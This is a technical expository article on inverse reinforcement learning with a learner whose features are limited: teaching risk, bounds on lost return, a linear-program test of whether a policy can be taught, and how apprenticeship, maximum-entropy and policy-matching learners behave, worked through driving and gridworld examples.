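Suppose a driver minds speed only on wet roads, where driving fast has a reward of −1. With only the features "wet" and "fast", the best weights are −1/3 each, which leave an error of 1/3 in every condition except dry and slow. The largest error, e, is therefore 1/3, and at γ = 0.9 the loss is at most 6.7 out of a possible 10. Adding a constant feature lowers e to 1/4 and the limit on the loss to 5. The constant doesn't help the learner, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return, but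 the teacher should allow for one when measuring the residual.

The loss can reach the limit of 5 if the car can choose its conditions freely. Suppose the teacher spends half the time driving slowly on wet roads and half driving fast on dry ones, which incurs no penalty. A learner that spends half the time driving fast on wet roads and half driving slowly on dry ones has the same averages for "wet" and "fast", but loses 5.

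In other cases the residual exaggerates the harm. For example, the shift in reward between alternating junctions and stretches of road changes no behaviour, so a learner whose features miss only this shift can have a large residual and lose nothing. The largest residual may also occur in a state that neither policy visits often. But a teacher can't rely on this, because a learner whose features don't capture what is special about a state may go there more often than the teacher does.

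### The worldview matrix and teaching risk

Haug and colleagues compare weights instead of rewards. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of k true features, R\*(s) = w\*·φ(s), with w\* scaled to length 1. The teacher knows this reward. The learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where the worldview matrix A has k columns and one row for each of the learner's features. In the simplest case, A keeps only some of the true features, but it can also combine them.

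The kernel of A is the set of vectors v for which Av = 0. These are the changes in the true features that make no difference to the learner's features. The teaching risk is

ρ(A; w\*) = the maximum of w\*·v over all v in the kernel with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The teaching risk ρ is the most that the reward can change, per unit of change in the true features, while the learner's features stay the same. If w\* = p + q, where p lies in the kernel and q is perpendicular to it, then w\*·v = p·v for any v in the kernel. Among unit vectors in the kernel, this is largest when v points along p, so ρ is the length of p, which lies between 0 and 1.

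The learner's rewards have the form u·Aφ(s), which equals (Aᵀu)·φ(s), so the learner can express exactly the weight vectors that are weighted sums of the rows of A. Of these, q is the closest to w\*. The teacher can compute ρ by using least squares to fit w\* as a weighted sum of the rows of A, then taking the length of the residual.

For example, suppose a driver cares about keeping a safe distance, staying on the road and using the right lane, with weights (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). Each feature is 1 when its condition is met and 0 otherwise. The weight vector has length 1, since 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1.

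| What the learner has | Rows of A | Hidden part p | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and road | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1/3) | 0.333 |
| Only the sum of distance and road | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1/3) | 0.333 |
| Distance only | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 2/3, 1/3) | 0.745 |

The learner that has only the sum can't tell tailgating from leaving the road, but this doesn't raise its teaching risk, because the driver minds both equally. If the driver's weights were (0.9, 0.3, 0.316), the same learner's teaching risk would be 0.53, compared with 0.316 for a learner with separate features for distance and road.

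### From teaching risk to lost return

Let d = μ(πᵀ) − μ(πᴸ) be the difference between the teacher's and the learner's feature expectations, measured in the true features. If the learner has matched everything it can see, then Ad = 0, so d lies in the kernel and

|w\*·d| ≤ ρ‖d‖.

Haug and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this to a learner whose match is only approximate. If ‖Ad‖ < δ, then

|w\*·d| < δ/σ(A) + ρ · diam μ(Π).

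Here δ is the mismatch in the learner's own features, and diam μ(Π) is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The number σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales any vector perpendicular to its kernel, so a small σ(A) means that the learner detects some differences only weakly.

The proof splits d into a hidden part h, which lies in the kernel, and a visible part g, which is perpendicular to it.

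1. Since Ah = 0, Ag = Ad. The definition of σ(A) then gives ‖g‖ ≤ ‖Ad‖/σ(A) < δ/σ(A).
2. Since w\* has length 1, |w\*·g| ≤ ‖g‖ < δ/σ(A).
3. By the definition of ρ, |w\*·h| ≤ ρ‖h‖. Since h is no longer than d, this is at most ρ times the diameter.
4. Adding the results of steps 2 and 3 gives the theorem.

The first term can matter even when ρ is zero. Suppose a learner has all three of the driver's features but receives the right-lane feature at a hundredth of its normal size. Nothing is hidden, so ρ = 0, but σ(A) = 0.01. At γ = 0.9, a teacher who always uses the right lane has a feature expectation of 10 for the right-lane feature, which the learner receives as 0.1. A learner that tolerates a mismatch of just over 0.1 may therefore never use the right lane.

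The second term is often larger than it needs to be. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that some policy can produce any combination of the three features at every step. The diameter is then 10√3, or about 17.3. For a learner that lacks only the right-lane feature and matches the other two exactly, the theorem bounds the loss at 5.8. The largest possible loss is 3.3, which occurs when the teacher always uses the right lane and the learner never does. For the learner that has only the distance feature, the bound is 12.9 and the largest possible loss is 10. These bounds are too high because the diameter is the distance between the two most different policies, and a learner that has matched some features can't differ from the teacher that much.

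Theorem 2 considers how the teacher's best policy π\* looks to the learner. It shows that there is a weight vector u of length 1, over the learner's features, for which

max over μ of u·Aμ − u·Aμ(π\*) ≤ diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²),

where μ ranges over the feature expectations of all policies and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. In words, if the teaching risk is small, the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under some reward that the learner can express. That reward is the visible part q of the true weights, rescaled. Since π\* is optimal, (p + q)·(μ − μ(π\*)) ≤ 0 for every μ, so q·(μ − μ(π\*)) can't exceed ρ times the diameter. The factors ‖A‖ and √(1 − ρ²) come from rescaling the learner's weights to length 1.

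The last factor is 0.35 at ρ = 1/3 and 1.12 at ρ = 0.745, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward exists, and the learner may infer a different one. "Nearly optimal" also allows the policy to fall short of optimal. The next section covers Haug and colleagues' Proposition 1, which concerns whether the policy can look exactly optimal.

### Units and impossible directions

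Teaching risk depends on the units of the true features. Suppose the teacher of the three-feature driver records the right-lane feature as 10 instead of 1. Its weight must then fall from 1/3 to 1/30 to keep the reward the same. Rescaling the weights to length 1 gives the learner that lacks this feature a teaching risk of about 0.035 instead of 0.333, though the task has not changed.

The diameter grows at the same time, from 17.3 to 101. In the original units of reward, Theorem 1 now limits the loss to 3.4, very close to the real worst case of 3.3. Recording the feature as 0.1 instead raises the teaching risk to 0.96 and the limit to 47, although the best and worst policies are only 16.7 apart. A teaching risk therefore means little without the corresponding spread of feature expectations. The limit is valid in any units, so a teacher can try several and use the lowest limit.

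Teaching risk also counts hidden directions along which no two policies differ. Suppose the driver's third feature is sunshine instead of the right lane. A learner that lacks this feature still has a teaching risk of 1/3 but loses nothing, since no policy can change the weather. The same problem arises on a grid with one feature per region. An agent is always in exactly one region, so every policy's feature expectations add up to 1/(1−γ). If there are two regions with equal reward, a learner that sees only the difference between the two features misses only their sum, which is the same for every policy. Its teaching risk is 1, the highest possible, even though all policies are equally good.

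Restricting the maximum that defines ρ fixes this problem. Let D be the set of all linear combinations of differences between policies' feature expectations, and let ρ_D be the maximum over only the vectors in both the kernel and D. Then ρ_D is never larger than ρ. When the learner matches its features exactly, d lies in both sets, so the loss is at most ρ_D‖d‖. In the sunshine and two-region examples, ρ_D is zero.

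When the match is only approximate, the teacher must also recalculate σ(A) for the directions in D, and the new value can be smaller. If one of these directions is almost in the kernel, a tiny mismatch in the learner's features can correspond to a large difference in behaviour.

### Teaching risk and measured performance

Haug and colleagues tested how well teaching risk predicts performance on a 20-by-20 grid, which they divided into 100 blocks of four cells with one true feature per block. For each number of learner features from 1 to 100, they drew five random worldview matrices, each with new random reward weights, which makes 500 learners in each plot. The teacher demonstrated an optimal policy, and the learner tried to match that policy's feature expectations with a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Haug and colleagues ran the test with discount factors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

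In all three plots, the learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. But many learners with a fairly high teaching risk also did well, and Haug and colleagues call the bound in Theorem 1 "overly conservative in general". Learners with a high teaching risk did better when γ was larger. Haug and colleagues explain that an agent that discounts heavily must reach a good block quickly, so it has to know where the good blocks are, while a patient agent needs to know of only one, even if it is far away. Teaching risk does not depend on γ, so it can't predict this difference.

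A rough calculation shows how conservative the bound is. With γ = 0.9 and travel time ignored, feature expectations are at most 14.1 apart. If the weights point in a random direction, the largest and smallest of the 100 are typically about 0.25 and −0.25, so the best and worst policies differ by about 5 in return. The bound is therefore informative only if it is below 5, which requires ρ below about 0.35. Since ρ² is on average the fraction of dimensions that the learner lacks, the learner would need about 88 of the 100 before the theorem guaranteed anything.

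These results do not show that a high teaching risk is usually harmless. The theorem covers the worst policy a learner could choose among those that match the demonstrations, while the experiment recorded only the policy one algorithm chose. Random matrices also spread the missing information over all the blocks. A real car is more likely to lack one specific ability, such as recognising a school crossing, and most of the reward may depend on that ability.

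### Who can compute it

Computing ρ requires w\*. A reviewer of Haug and colleagues' paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS objected that people usually turn to inverse reinforcement learning because they don't know w\*. The reviewer raised the paper's score after Haug and colleagues clarified how to compute ρ. In the published paper, the teacher computes ρ, and Haug and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the environment, the true reward and the learner's worldview matrix. Such a teacher still has a reason to give demonstrations, because a learner such as a car can't use a reward function that refers to things its sensors don't detect.

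The assumption is still strong, since even Abbeel and Ng doubted that they could write down their own driving weights. But a rough estimate is enough, because projecting a vector onto the kernel never makes it longer. If the teacher's estimate of w\* is off by a distance of 0.1, the resulting teaching risk is off by at most 0.1. A feature that the teacher has left out of φ altogether is harder to guard against, because this bound covers only errors in the weights of the listed features.

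Another reviewer pointed out that the theory covers only learners whose features are a linear transformation of the true ones. It excludes a learner that uses the product of "wet" and "fast", for example, because the product is not a weighted sum of the two. If there are finitely many states, the teacher can avoid this restriction by giving each state its own true feature. The columns of A are then the learner's feature vectors, whatever they are, and w\* is the list of true rewards scaled to length 1. Teaching risk becomes the size of the residuals over all states, relative to the size of the rewards.

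For the driver who minds speed only on wet roads, this description has one feature for each of the four combinations of wet or dry and fast or slow, and it gives a teaching risk of 0.58. If the teacher instead lists "wet", "fast" and their product as the true features, the teaching risk is 1, because all the weight is on the product, which the learner lacks. The four-feature description gives a tighter limit because it reflects how well "wet" and "fast" partly predict their product. Restricting it to directions that policies can produce lowers the teaching risk to 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 10 between the two policies in the earlier example gives their exact difference in return, 5. But to use this description, the teacher must know the true reward in every state, which is feasible for four driving conditions and unrealistic for a city's roads.

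## Testing whether the desired policy can still be taught

A learner whose features can't express the true reward may still learn to behave perfectly, because many wrong rewards lead to the right actions. A policy-matching teacher only needs the learner to choose those actions, so before giving any demonstrations, the teacher can check whether some reward that the learner can express leads to the desired policy. With finitely many states and known transition probabilities, this check is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

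### Four situations

Suppose a learner has only the features "wet" and "fast", and drivers choose the car's speed at each moment but can't influence the weather. Whether a driver can teach this learner depends on what the driver cares about. A reward is trivial if it makes every policy optimal.

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| The true reward is representable | The driver dislikes speed on any road |
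| It is representable after potential shaping and rescaling | The driver dislikes speed and enjoys sunshine |
| It is not, but some representable reward makes the teacher's policy optimal | The driver dislikes speed only on wet roads, and drives slowly everywhere |
| Only trivial representable rewards make the teacher's policy optimal | The driver dislikes speed on wet roads and enjoys it on dry ones |

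Shaping can remove the enjoyment of sunshine completely. If h(s) is the expected discounted amount of sunshine from state s onwards, the sunshine in s itself is h(s) − γE[h(s′)], so adding the shaping term γE[h(s′)] − h(s) cancels it. This leaves a dislike of speed, which the learner can express, and the new reward ranks all policies the same way as the original. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a general criterion for when two rewards rank all policies identically. It treats each reward as a vector and discards the part that has no effect on comparisons between policies. The rankings are identical exactly when the angle between the remaining parts is zero.

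The driver who dislikes speed only on wet roads is different, because no amount of shaping makes this reward a weighted sum of "wet" and "fast". But a weight of −1 on "fast" makes driving slowly everywhere the best policy, and that policy is also optimal under the true reward, because this driver has no objection to driving slowly on dry roads. The learner can therefore get an optimal policy from a wrong reward, provided the driver demonstrates driving slowly everywhere. Driving fast on dry roads and slowly on wet ones is equally good by the true reward, but the first behavior requires the weight on "fast" to be at least zero and the second requires it to be at most zero. Only a weight of zero fits both, and it gives the learner no reason to slow down on wet roads.

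If the driver enjoys speed on dry roads, that unteachable policy is the only optimal one. The weight on "fast" must be zero, and a weight on "wet" doesn't favor one policy over another.

### Haug and colleagues' Proposition 1

Haug and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their Proposition 1 states that if the teaching risk (the length of the hidden part of the true weights) is positive, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The zero reward must be an exception. If the proposition applied to all tasks, the driver who cares about speed only on wet roads could never make a truly optimal policy look optimal to the learner.

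The proposition assumes that the feature expectations of all policies form a solid region with a smooth boundary, like a ball. The proof is as follows.

1. The optimal policy's feature expectations μ\* lie on the boundary of the region, where the true weight vector w\* is perpendicular to the surface.
2. If the teaching risk is positive, the learner fails to detect some direction v that is not perpendicular to w\*. This direction is not tangent to the surface, so a short step along v or against it leads inside the region.
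3. The point inside looks the same to the learner as μ\*. From there, a policy can change its feature expectations slightly in any direction.
4. Under any non-zero reward that the learner can express, one of these changes is an improvement. The point inside is therefore not optimal to the learner, and neither is μ\*.

The proposition can be false without the smooth boundary, which Haug and colleagues call a technical assumption needed only for the proofs. The assumption also does not fit their own model, which has finitely many states and actions.

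The occupancy of a state and action is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes that action in that state. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the occupancies of all policies are the weighted averages of finitely many points, one for each deterministic policy (a policy that always takes the same action in a given state). The occupancies therefore form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, which *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes by linear constraints. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that its corners are exactly the deterministic policies. With two states and two actions, for example, a policy's occupancies are four numbers, but the possible values all lie in a plane and fill a polygon with at most four corners. Adding up the feature vectors, weighted by occupancy, gives the feature expectations,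 so these form a polytope too.

Corners help the teacher because a whole cone of weight vectors makes a corner optimal, while only one direction of the weight vector makes a point on a smooth surface optimal. This cone is given by the optimality inequalities that describe the consistent reward set. The learner only needs to express some weight vector inside it, which need not be w\*.

### An example with corners

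The following example is calculated from Haug and colleagues' definitions but does not appear in their paper. An agent chooses once among three outcomes with feature vectors a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0, 0). By randomizing its choice, it can also reach any point in the triangle between them. The learner has only the first feature.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner sees | 1 | 0 | 0 |
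| True reward if w\* = (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| True reward if w\* = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

With w\* = (0.8, 0.6), the best outcome is a. The hidden part of the weights is (0, 0.6), so the teaching risk is 0.6. Any positive weight on the first feature makes outcome a the only optimal choice. This contradicts Proposition 1, which would imply that outcome a looks suboptimal to the learner under every non-zero reward. A feature-matching learner also succeeds, because a is the only point in the triangle whose first coordinate is 1.

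With w\* = (0.6, 0.8), the best outcome is b, and the teaching risk rises to 0.8. The learner can't tell b from c. With a positive weight it prefers a, and with a negative weight b and c tie for best. A feature-matching learner that sees the teacher choose b may therefore choose c and lose 0.8, the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

Outcome a is the only optimal choice in the cone where w₁ > 0 and w₁ > w₂, and the learner can express a weight vector in that cone, (1, 0). Outcome b is the only optimal choice in the cone where w₂ > 0 and w₂ > w₁, but the learner can express only weight vectors with w₂ = 0. The teaching risk, 0.6 in the successful case and 0.8 in the other, does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the weights and features, not on which policies are possible.

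### An example without corners

Now suppose that the attainable feature expectations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The true weights are w\* = (cos θ, sin θ), and the learner still has only the first feature. It again follows from the definitions that the best point is w\*, with a return of 1, and that the teaching risk is sin θ.

Given a demonstration of this optimum, a feature-matching learner can end up at any point whose first coordinate is cos θ. The worst such point is (cos θ, −sin θ), where the return is cos²θ − sin²θ and the loss is 2 sin²θ. A learner that instead maximises the visible feature goes to (1, 0), where the return is cos θ and the loss is 1 − cos θ.

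| | θ = 30° | θ = 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching risk | 0.5 | 0.866 |
| Largest loss when matching features | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Loss when maximising the visible feature | 0.134 | 0.5 |

Proposition 1 holds here. Only (1, 0) and (−1, 0) look optimal to the learner under a non-zero reward, so the true optimum looks suboptimal at both angles. The loss also equals its bound, which is the teaching risk times the distance between the two policies' feature expectations. Haug and colleagues note that this happens when the two policies differ only along the hidden part of the weights.

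The maximising learner loses less, even though it does not reproduce the demonstration. Returns range from −1 to 1, so at 60° the feature-matching learner can lose three quarters of the range, while the maximising learner loses a quarter. This assumes the maximising learner has correctly inferred that more of the first feature is better. If it had inferred the opposite, it would go to (−1, 0) and lose 1.5 at 60° and 1.87 at 30°.

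Many tasks have corners so blunt that the disc is a better model than the triangle. If the disc is replaced with a regular polygon that has n corners, one of them at (1, 0), that corner is optimal for all weight vectors within 180/n degrees of the horizontal axis. With eight corners, the learner's single feature is enough if the true weights are less than 22.5° from the axis, which corresponds to a teaching risk below 0.38. With 100 corners, the limit falls to 1.8°, or a teaching risk of 0.03. A rough approximation of the true weights is therefore enough when the best policy wins by a wide margin, but not when small changes in the weights would change which policy is best.

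### A linear program for the test

Few tasks are simple enough to draw, so the teacher needs a calculation. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm closely related to the test below. It takes a set of acceptable policies and looks for a reward function that makes all of them optimal. It compares them only with policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action, and maximises the margin by which the acceptable policies outperform the others. If the largest margin isn't positive, the algorithm reports that no suitable reward exists. Its reward function can take any value in any state. The test below, again derived from the published definitions, restricts the reward to weighted sums of the learner's features and considers a single policy π that is optimal by the true reward.

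1. Find the feature expectations μ(s) of following π from each state s by solving the linear equations μ(s) = φ(s) + γE[μ(s′)]. Brown and Niekum point out that this takes about as much work as evaluating one policy.
2. For each state s and each alternative action b, find μ(s, b) = φ(s) + γE[μ(s′)|b], the result of taking b once and then returning to π.
3. Convert the difference into the learner's features, d(s, b) = A(μ(s) − μ(s, b)), where A is the worldview matrix.
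4. Find the weights u and the margin m ≥ 0 that make m as large as possible, subject to

u·d(s, b) ≥ m for every b that is worse than π's action by the true reward

u·d(s, b) ≥ 0 for every b that is equally good

Σ u·d(s, b) = 1.

The last condition, which sums over all states and alternatives, fixes the scale of the weights. It also excludes trivial rewards, such as constant ones, that make every term of the sum zero.

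The three possible results correspond to three cases that Komanduru and Honorio (2019) distinguish in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for learners with one reward value per state.

A positive margin means the policy is teachable. Under the weights u, every action that looks optimal to the learner is also optimal by the true reward, so a learner that plans with u loses no true reward. If there are no equally good alternatives, π is the only optimal policy, as *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes for strict inequalities. In the triangle with w\* = (0.8, 0.6), outcome a passes the test with u = 0.5 and m = 0.5.

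If the result is zero, some non-trivial reward makes π optimal, but every such reward also makes a truly worse action optimal. This happens for outcome b when w\* = (0.6, 0.8). Comparing b with c gives d = 0, so no weight can separate them.

If the program has no solution, only trivial rewards make π optimal. This happens with the driver who enjoys speed on dry roads and dislikes it on wet ones. The two comparisons involve the same weight with opposite signs, so both can be at least zero only if the weight is zero, and then they sum to 0, not the required 1.

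### What a positive margin guarantees

A positive margin shows that the learner can express a suitable reward, u. Whether the learner will infer u depends on its algorithm, but a feature-matching learner doesn't need to. If its policy has exactly the same visible feature expectations as π, it also has the same return under u, which is the highest possible. The learner therefore takes only actions that are optimal under u in the states it visits, and these actions are also optimal under the true reward. This holds regardless of the size of the teaching risk.

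This protection disappears if the result is zero or infeasible. As long as the agent can start in any state and the true reward is not trivial, some worse policy always has the same visible feature expectations as the demonstration. For b in the triangle, that policy is c.

The margin also limits the loss when the match is only approximate. Suppose the learner's visible feature expectations are within δ of the teacher's. Its return under u is then at most ‖u‖δ below the maximum. Each truly worse action costs at least m under u, so the expected discounted number of such actions is at most ‖u‖δ/m. If the costliest single mistake loses g of true return, then

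loss ≤ g‖u‖δ/m.

In the successful triangle example, g = 0.8 and ‖u‖/m = 1, so a mismatch of 0.1 causes a loss of at most 0.08. For the same case, Theorem 1 of Haug and colleagues bounds the loss at 0.95, which is more than the difference between the best and worst outcomes. Their bound can't use the margin because the theorem applies to every task, including those where the policy can't be taught.

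The teacher often has to estimate the transition probabilities from observations, and errors in them carry over to the comparisons. Komanduru and Honorio show that a result of zero is then unreliable, because a tiny error can turn it into a positive margin or an infeasible program. No finite number of observations would settle whether the true margin is zero. If a reward whose absolute values add up to 1 makes the policy win every comparison by at least β > 0, errors of up to β/2 in the comparisons are tolerable, and a reward that their method finds from the estimates still makes the policy optimal in the real environment. The number of observations that their guarantee requires grows with 1/β², so halving β quadruples that number.

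### States that nobody visits

The test can be too strict because it compares actions in every state. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells in which the agent moves one cell left or right at each step and can't leave the row. The true rewards of the cells, from left to right, are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best policy goes to the right end and then alternates between the last two cells. The learner's only feature is 1 in the centre cell and 0 elsewhere. The true weight on this feature is 0, so the teaching risk is 1.

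With γ = 0.9, the test gives an infeasible program. From the second cell, the best policy moves right, through the centre, which gives 0.171 more discounted visits to the centre than moving left once would. The weight must therefore be at least zero. From the fourth cell, the best policy moves away from the centre, so the weight must be at most zero.

If the agent always starts in one of the two right-hand cells, the best policy never leaves them, so the comparison in the second cell no longer matters. A weight of −1 makes the learner avoid the centre, which leads to perfect behaviour even though the learner's reward expresses nothing the teacher values and the teaching risk is still 1.

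A modified program handles this case. It adds an unknown value V(s) for each state and requires

V(s) = u·Aφ(s) + γE[V(s′)|π(s)] in states that π visits

V(s) ≥ u·Aφ(s) + γE[V(s′)|b] + m for every alternative b in those states

V(s) ≥ u·Aφ(s) + γE[V(s′)|b] for every action b in all other states.

The last line ensures that V is at least as high as anything the learner could earn after leaving the demonstrated states. Keeping each weight between −1 and 1 fixes the scale. In the five-cell example, the largest margin is 0.9, with a weight of −1.

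Abel and colleagues treat unvisited states differently. In one of their examples, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, and they classify the task of making one policy better than the other as impossible. This is correct under their definition of a task, but a policy-matching teacher has no reason to care which one the learner adopts.

### When several policies would do

Too strict a requirement can also make a teachable task look impossible. Abel and colleagues prove that for some sets of policies, no reward function of the current state and action makes exactly those policies optimal, however many features the learner has. Suppose an agent has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to use the same action in both states. Another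 example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction is acceptable. They also tested randomly chosen sets of policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting found some sets that no reward could express.

A policy-matching teacher can usually avoid this difficulty by choosing one acceptable policy and testing it alone. If each state-action pair can have its own reward, any deterministic policy passes the test, because the designer can assign a reward of 1 to the policy's actions and 0 to all others. A policy can therefore fail only because the learner's features are limited.

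A teacher who would accept a small loss might instead divide the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The teacher then needs a reward that puts every acceptable policy at or above a threshold and every unacceptable one below it. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that such a reward exists exactly when no weighted average of the acceptable policies' occupancies equals a weighted average of the unacceptable ones'. Replacing occupancies with the learner's feature expectations adapts the condition to limited features.

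This condition is still stricter than necessary. In the triangle with w\* = (0.6, 0.8), a teacher who would accept a loss of 0.2 finds a and b acceptable, but not c. The condition fails because the learner sees b and c as identical, yet a positive weight still leads the learner to a, which is acceptable. A teacher whose best policy fails the test can therefore look for another policy to demonstrate.

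### Why soft-optimal behaviour is harder to reproduce

So far, the target has been a policy that always takes an optimal action. This only requires each chosen action to be at least as good as the alternatives, which leaves room for error in the weights. A soft-optimal demonstrator gives every action some probability, and reproducing those probabilities exactly is much harder because they determine how much better each action is than the others. Cao and colleagues proved that, in the maximal causal entropy model, all rewards that produce the same soft-optimal policy differ only by potential shaping.

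The learner can therefore reproduce such a policy only if its features can express the true reward, perhaps after shaping. Rescaling the reward helps only if the learner can also adjust λ, the size of the bonus for spreading probability across actions. A wrong reward, such as the one that penalizes speed on all roads, can no longer produce the right policy.

This is demanding because there are so many conditions to meet. In Rolland and colleagues' model of company investment, which has 400 states and 20 actions, a soft-optimal policy has 7,600 independent probabilities, while the reward has three weights, one for each feature. The learner can match all 7,600 only because the true reward was a weighted sum of those three features.

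In the triangle with w\* = (0.8, 0.6) and λ = 1, a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses a, b and c with probabilities of about 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. The learner sees b and c as identical, so it must give them equal probability. If it matches the demonstrator's 0.44 for a, it chooses b and c with probability 0.28 each, and its return is about 0.52, compared with the demonstrator's 0.57. If the teacher always chooses a instead, the learner can reproduce the policy exactly and get a return of 0.8.

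## Predicting what each kind of learner will infer

If no reward the learner can express leads to the teacher's policy, the learner will still return some policy. The policy it returns depends on what its algorithm minimises, and two learners that see the same demonstrations can make opposite mistakes.

In an invented example, a driver makes many separate trips and chooses on each one whether to take a shortcut. On 90% of trips, the shortcut saves one minute. On the other 10%, it saves ten minutes but passes a school. The true reward is the number of minutes saved, minus 30 for passing the school. The driver therefore always takes the one-minute shortcut and never the school shortcut, for an average return of 0.9 per trip.

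The learner observes every choice and can distinguish the two kinds of trip, but its reward has only one feature, minutes saved, with weight u. Taking the one-minute shortcut requires u ≥ 0, and refusing the school shortcut requires u ≤ 0. Only u = 0 fits both, and it gives every route the same reward, so the policy is unteachable.

### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng look for a policy whose feature expectations equal the demonstrator's, μ_E. The projection version of their algorithm repeatedly moves a point μ̄ towards μ_E.

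1. Pick any policy and let μ̄ be its feature expectations.
2. Set w = μ_E − μ̄, the gap that remains. Stop if its length is at most a tolerance ε.
3. Find the optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s) and compute its feature expectations μ.
4. Move μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ, then go back to step 2.

The max-margin version instead chooses w so that the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin. With k features, both versions stop after a number of rounds that grows slightly faster than k/((1−γ)²ε²). Both produce a list of policies, and either a person picks one or the learner mixes them by making a weighted random choice before each trajectory.

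None of these steps requires features that can express the true reward. The demonstrator's feature expectations are attainable whatever reward produced them, so the gap still closes. A successful run is therefore not evidence that the features are adequate.

In the shortcut example, the driver saves an average of 0.9 minutes per trip. Suppose the algorithm starts with a policy that never takes a shortcut. The gap is 0.9, so w is positive, and the optimal policy for a positive w takes every shortcut and saves 1.9 minutes. Following that policy on 47% of trips and taking no shortcut on the rest matches the driver's 0.9 minutes, so the algorithm stops. If it starts instead with a policy that takes only the school shortcut, it ends with a policy that takes that shortcut on 90% of school trips and never takes the one-minute shortcut. Both results save 0.9 minutes and are equivalent under the features,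 so which one the algorithm returns depends on where it starts.

A person who picks from the list can do better because they supply information that the features lack. In the run that starts without shortcuts, the list contains "never take a shortcut" and "always take one", and anyone who knows about the school would pick the first.

The weights from such a run do not reliably indicate what the demonstrator wants. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward" in the max-margin version as a classifier that separates the expert from the learner's earlier policies. The classifier changes as those policies change.

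Neu and Szepesvári (2007) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* that the result also depends on the units of the features. A mismatch within the tolerance can hide a large loss, as it did when the learner received the right-lane feature at a hundredth of its normal size.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues object that many policies, and many mixtures of policies, have the same feature expectations, and that Abbeel and Ng give no rule for choosing among them. They choose the distribution over paths with the highest entropy, roughly the most random one that still matches the demonstrator's feature expectations. Any other choice would favour some paths for reasons that have no basis in the features. The algorithm adjusts the weights θ until the learner's feature expectations equal the demonstrator's.

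1. Start with any weights.
2. Work backwards from the end of the task to find the probability of each action in each state.
3. Work forwards from the start to find how often the resulting policy visits each state, which gives its feature expectations.
4. Add to θ a small multiple of the demonstrator's feature expectations minus the learner's, and go back to step 2.

Step 4 also raises the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated paths, because maximising this probability is the same problem as matching the expectations with maximum entropy. When the environment is deterministic, this problem has no misleading local optima, so the starting weights do not affect the final policy.

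In the shortcut example, the model takes a shortcut that saves m minutes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−um)). Write p₁ for this probability on one-minute trips and p₁₀ for it on school trips. Matching the driver's average requires

0.9p₁ + 0.1 × 10p₁₀ = 0.9.

The solution is u = −0.018, which gives p₁ = 0.50 and p₁₀ = 0.45. The learner's choice probabilities are close to even on every trip, and its negative weight implies that the driver slightly dislikes saving time. The sign is wrong because, on average per trip, the driver turned down savings of 1.0 minute by avoiding the school and accepted savings of only 0.9 minutes elsewhere.

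Choosing randomly among outcomes that look the same can limit the learner's loss. In the triangle from the previous section, a feature-matching learner that saw the teacher choose outcome b could choose the worthless outcome c every time and lose 0.8. The maximum-entropy learner can't distinguish b from c either, but it approaches an even split between them, which loses 0.4. Its loss grows with the number of worthless outcomes that look like b. With nine of them, it would choose b only a tenth of the time and lose 0.72.

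Software may not return the exact solution. When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an exact algorithm and reports that it learns rewards better than the approximate algorithms do.

### Matching the policy

Feature expectations compress a whole policy into k numbers. Neu and Szepesvári instead compare the learner's action probabilities with the demonstrator's, state by state. Their loss is

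J = Σₛ f(s) Σₐ (π_θ(a|s) − π_E(a|s))²,

where f(s) is the share of the demonstration spent in state s, π_E gives the demonstrator's observed action frequencies, and π_θ is the learner's policy. The learner does not set π_θ directly. It sets the reward weights θ, and the policy follows from them.

1. Compute Q\* for the current weights.
2. Convert Q\* into a policy with the Boltzmann rule.
3. Find how J changes with each weight. For a linear reward, the derivative of Q\*(s, a) with respect to a weight is the discounted total of that weight's feature after taking a and then acting optimally.
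4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that reduces J, and go back to step 1.

Equal steps in the weights can change the policy by very different amounts. Neu and Szepesvári therefore also use natural gradients, which measure each step by how much it changes the policy. With small enough steps, the learner then follows the same path through the space of policies whatever units the features have.

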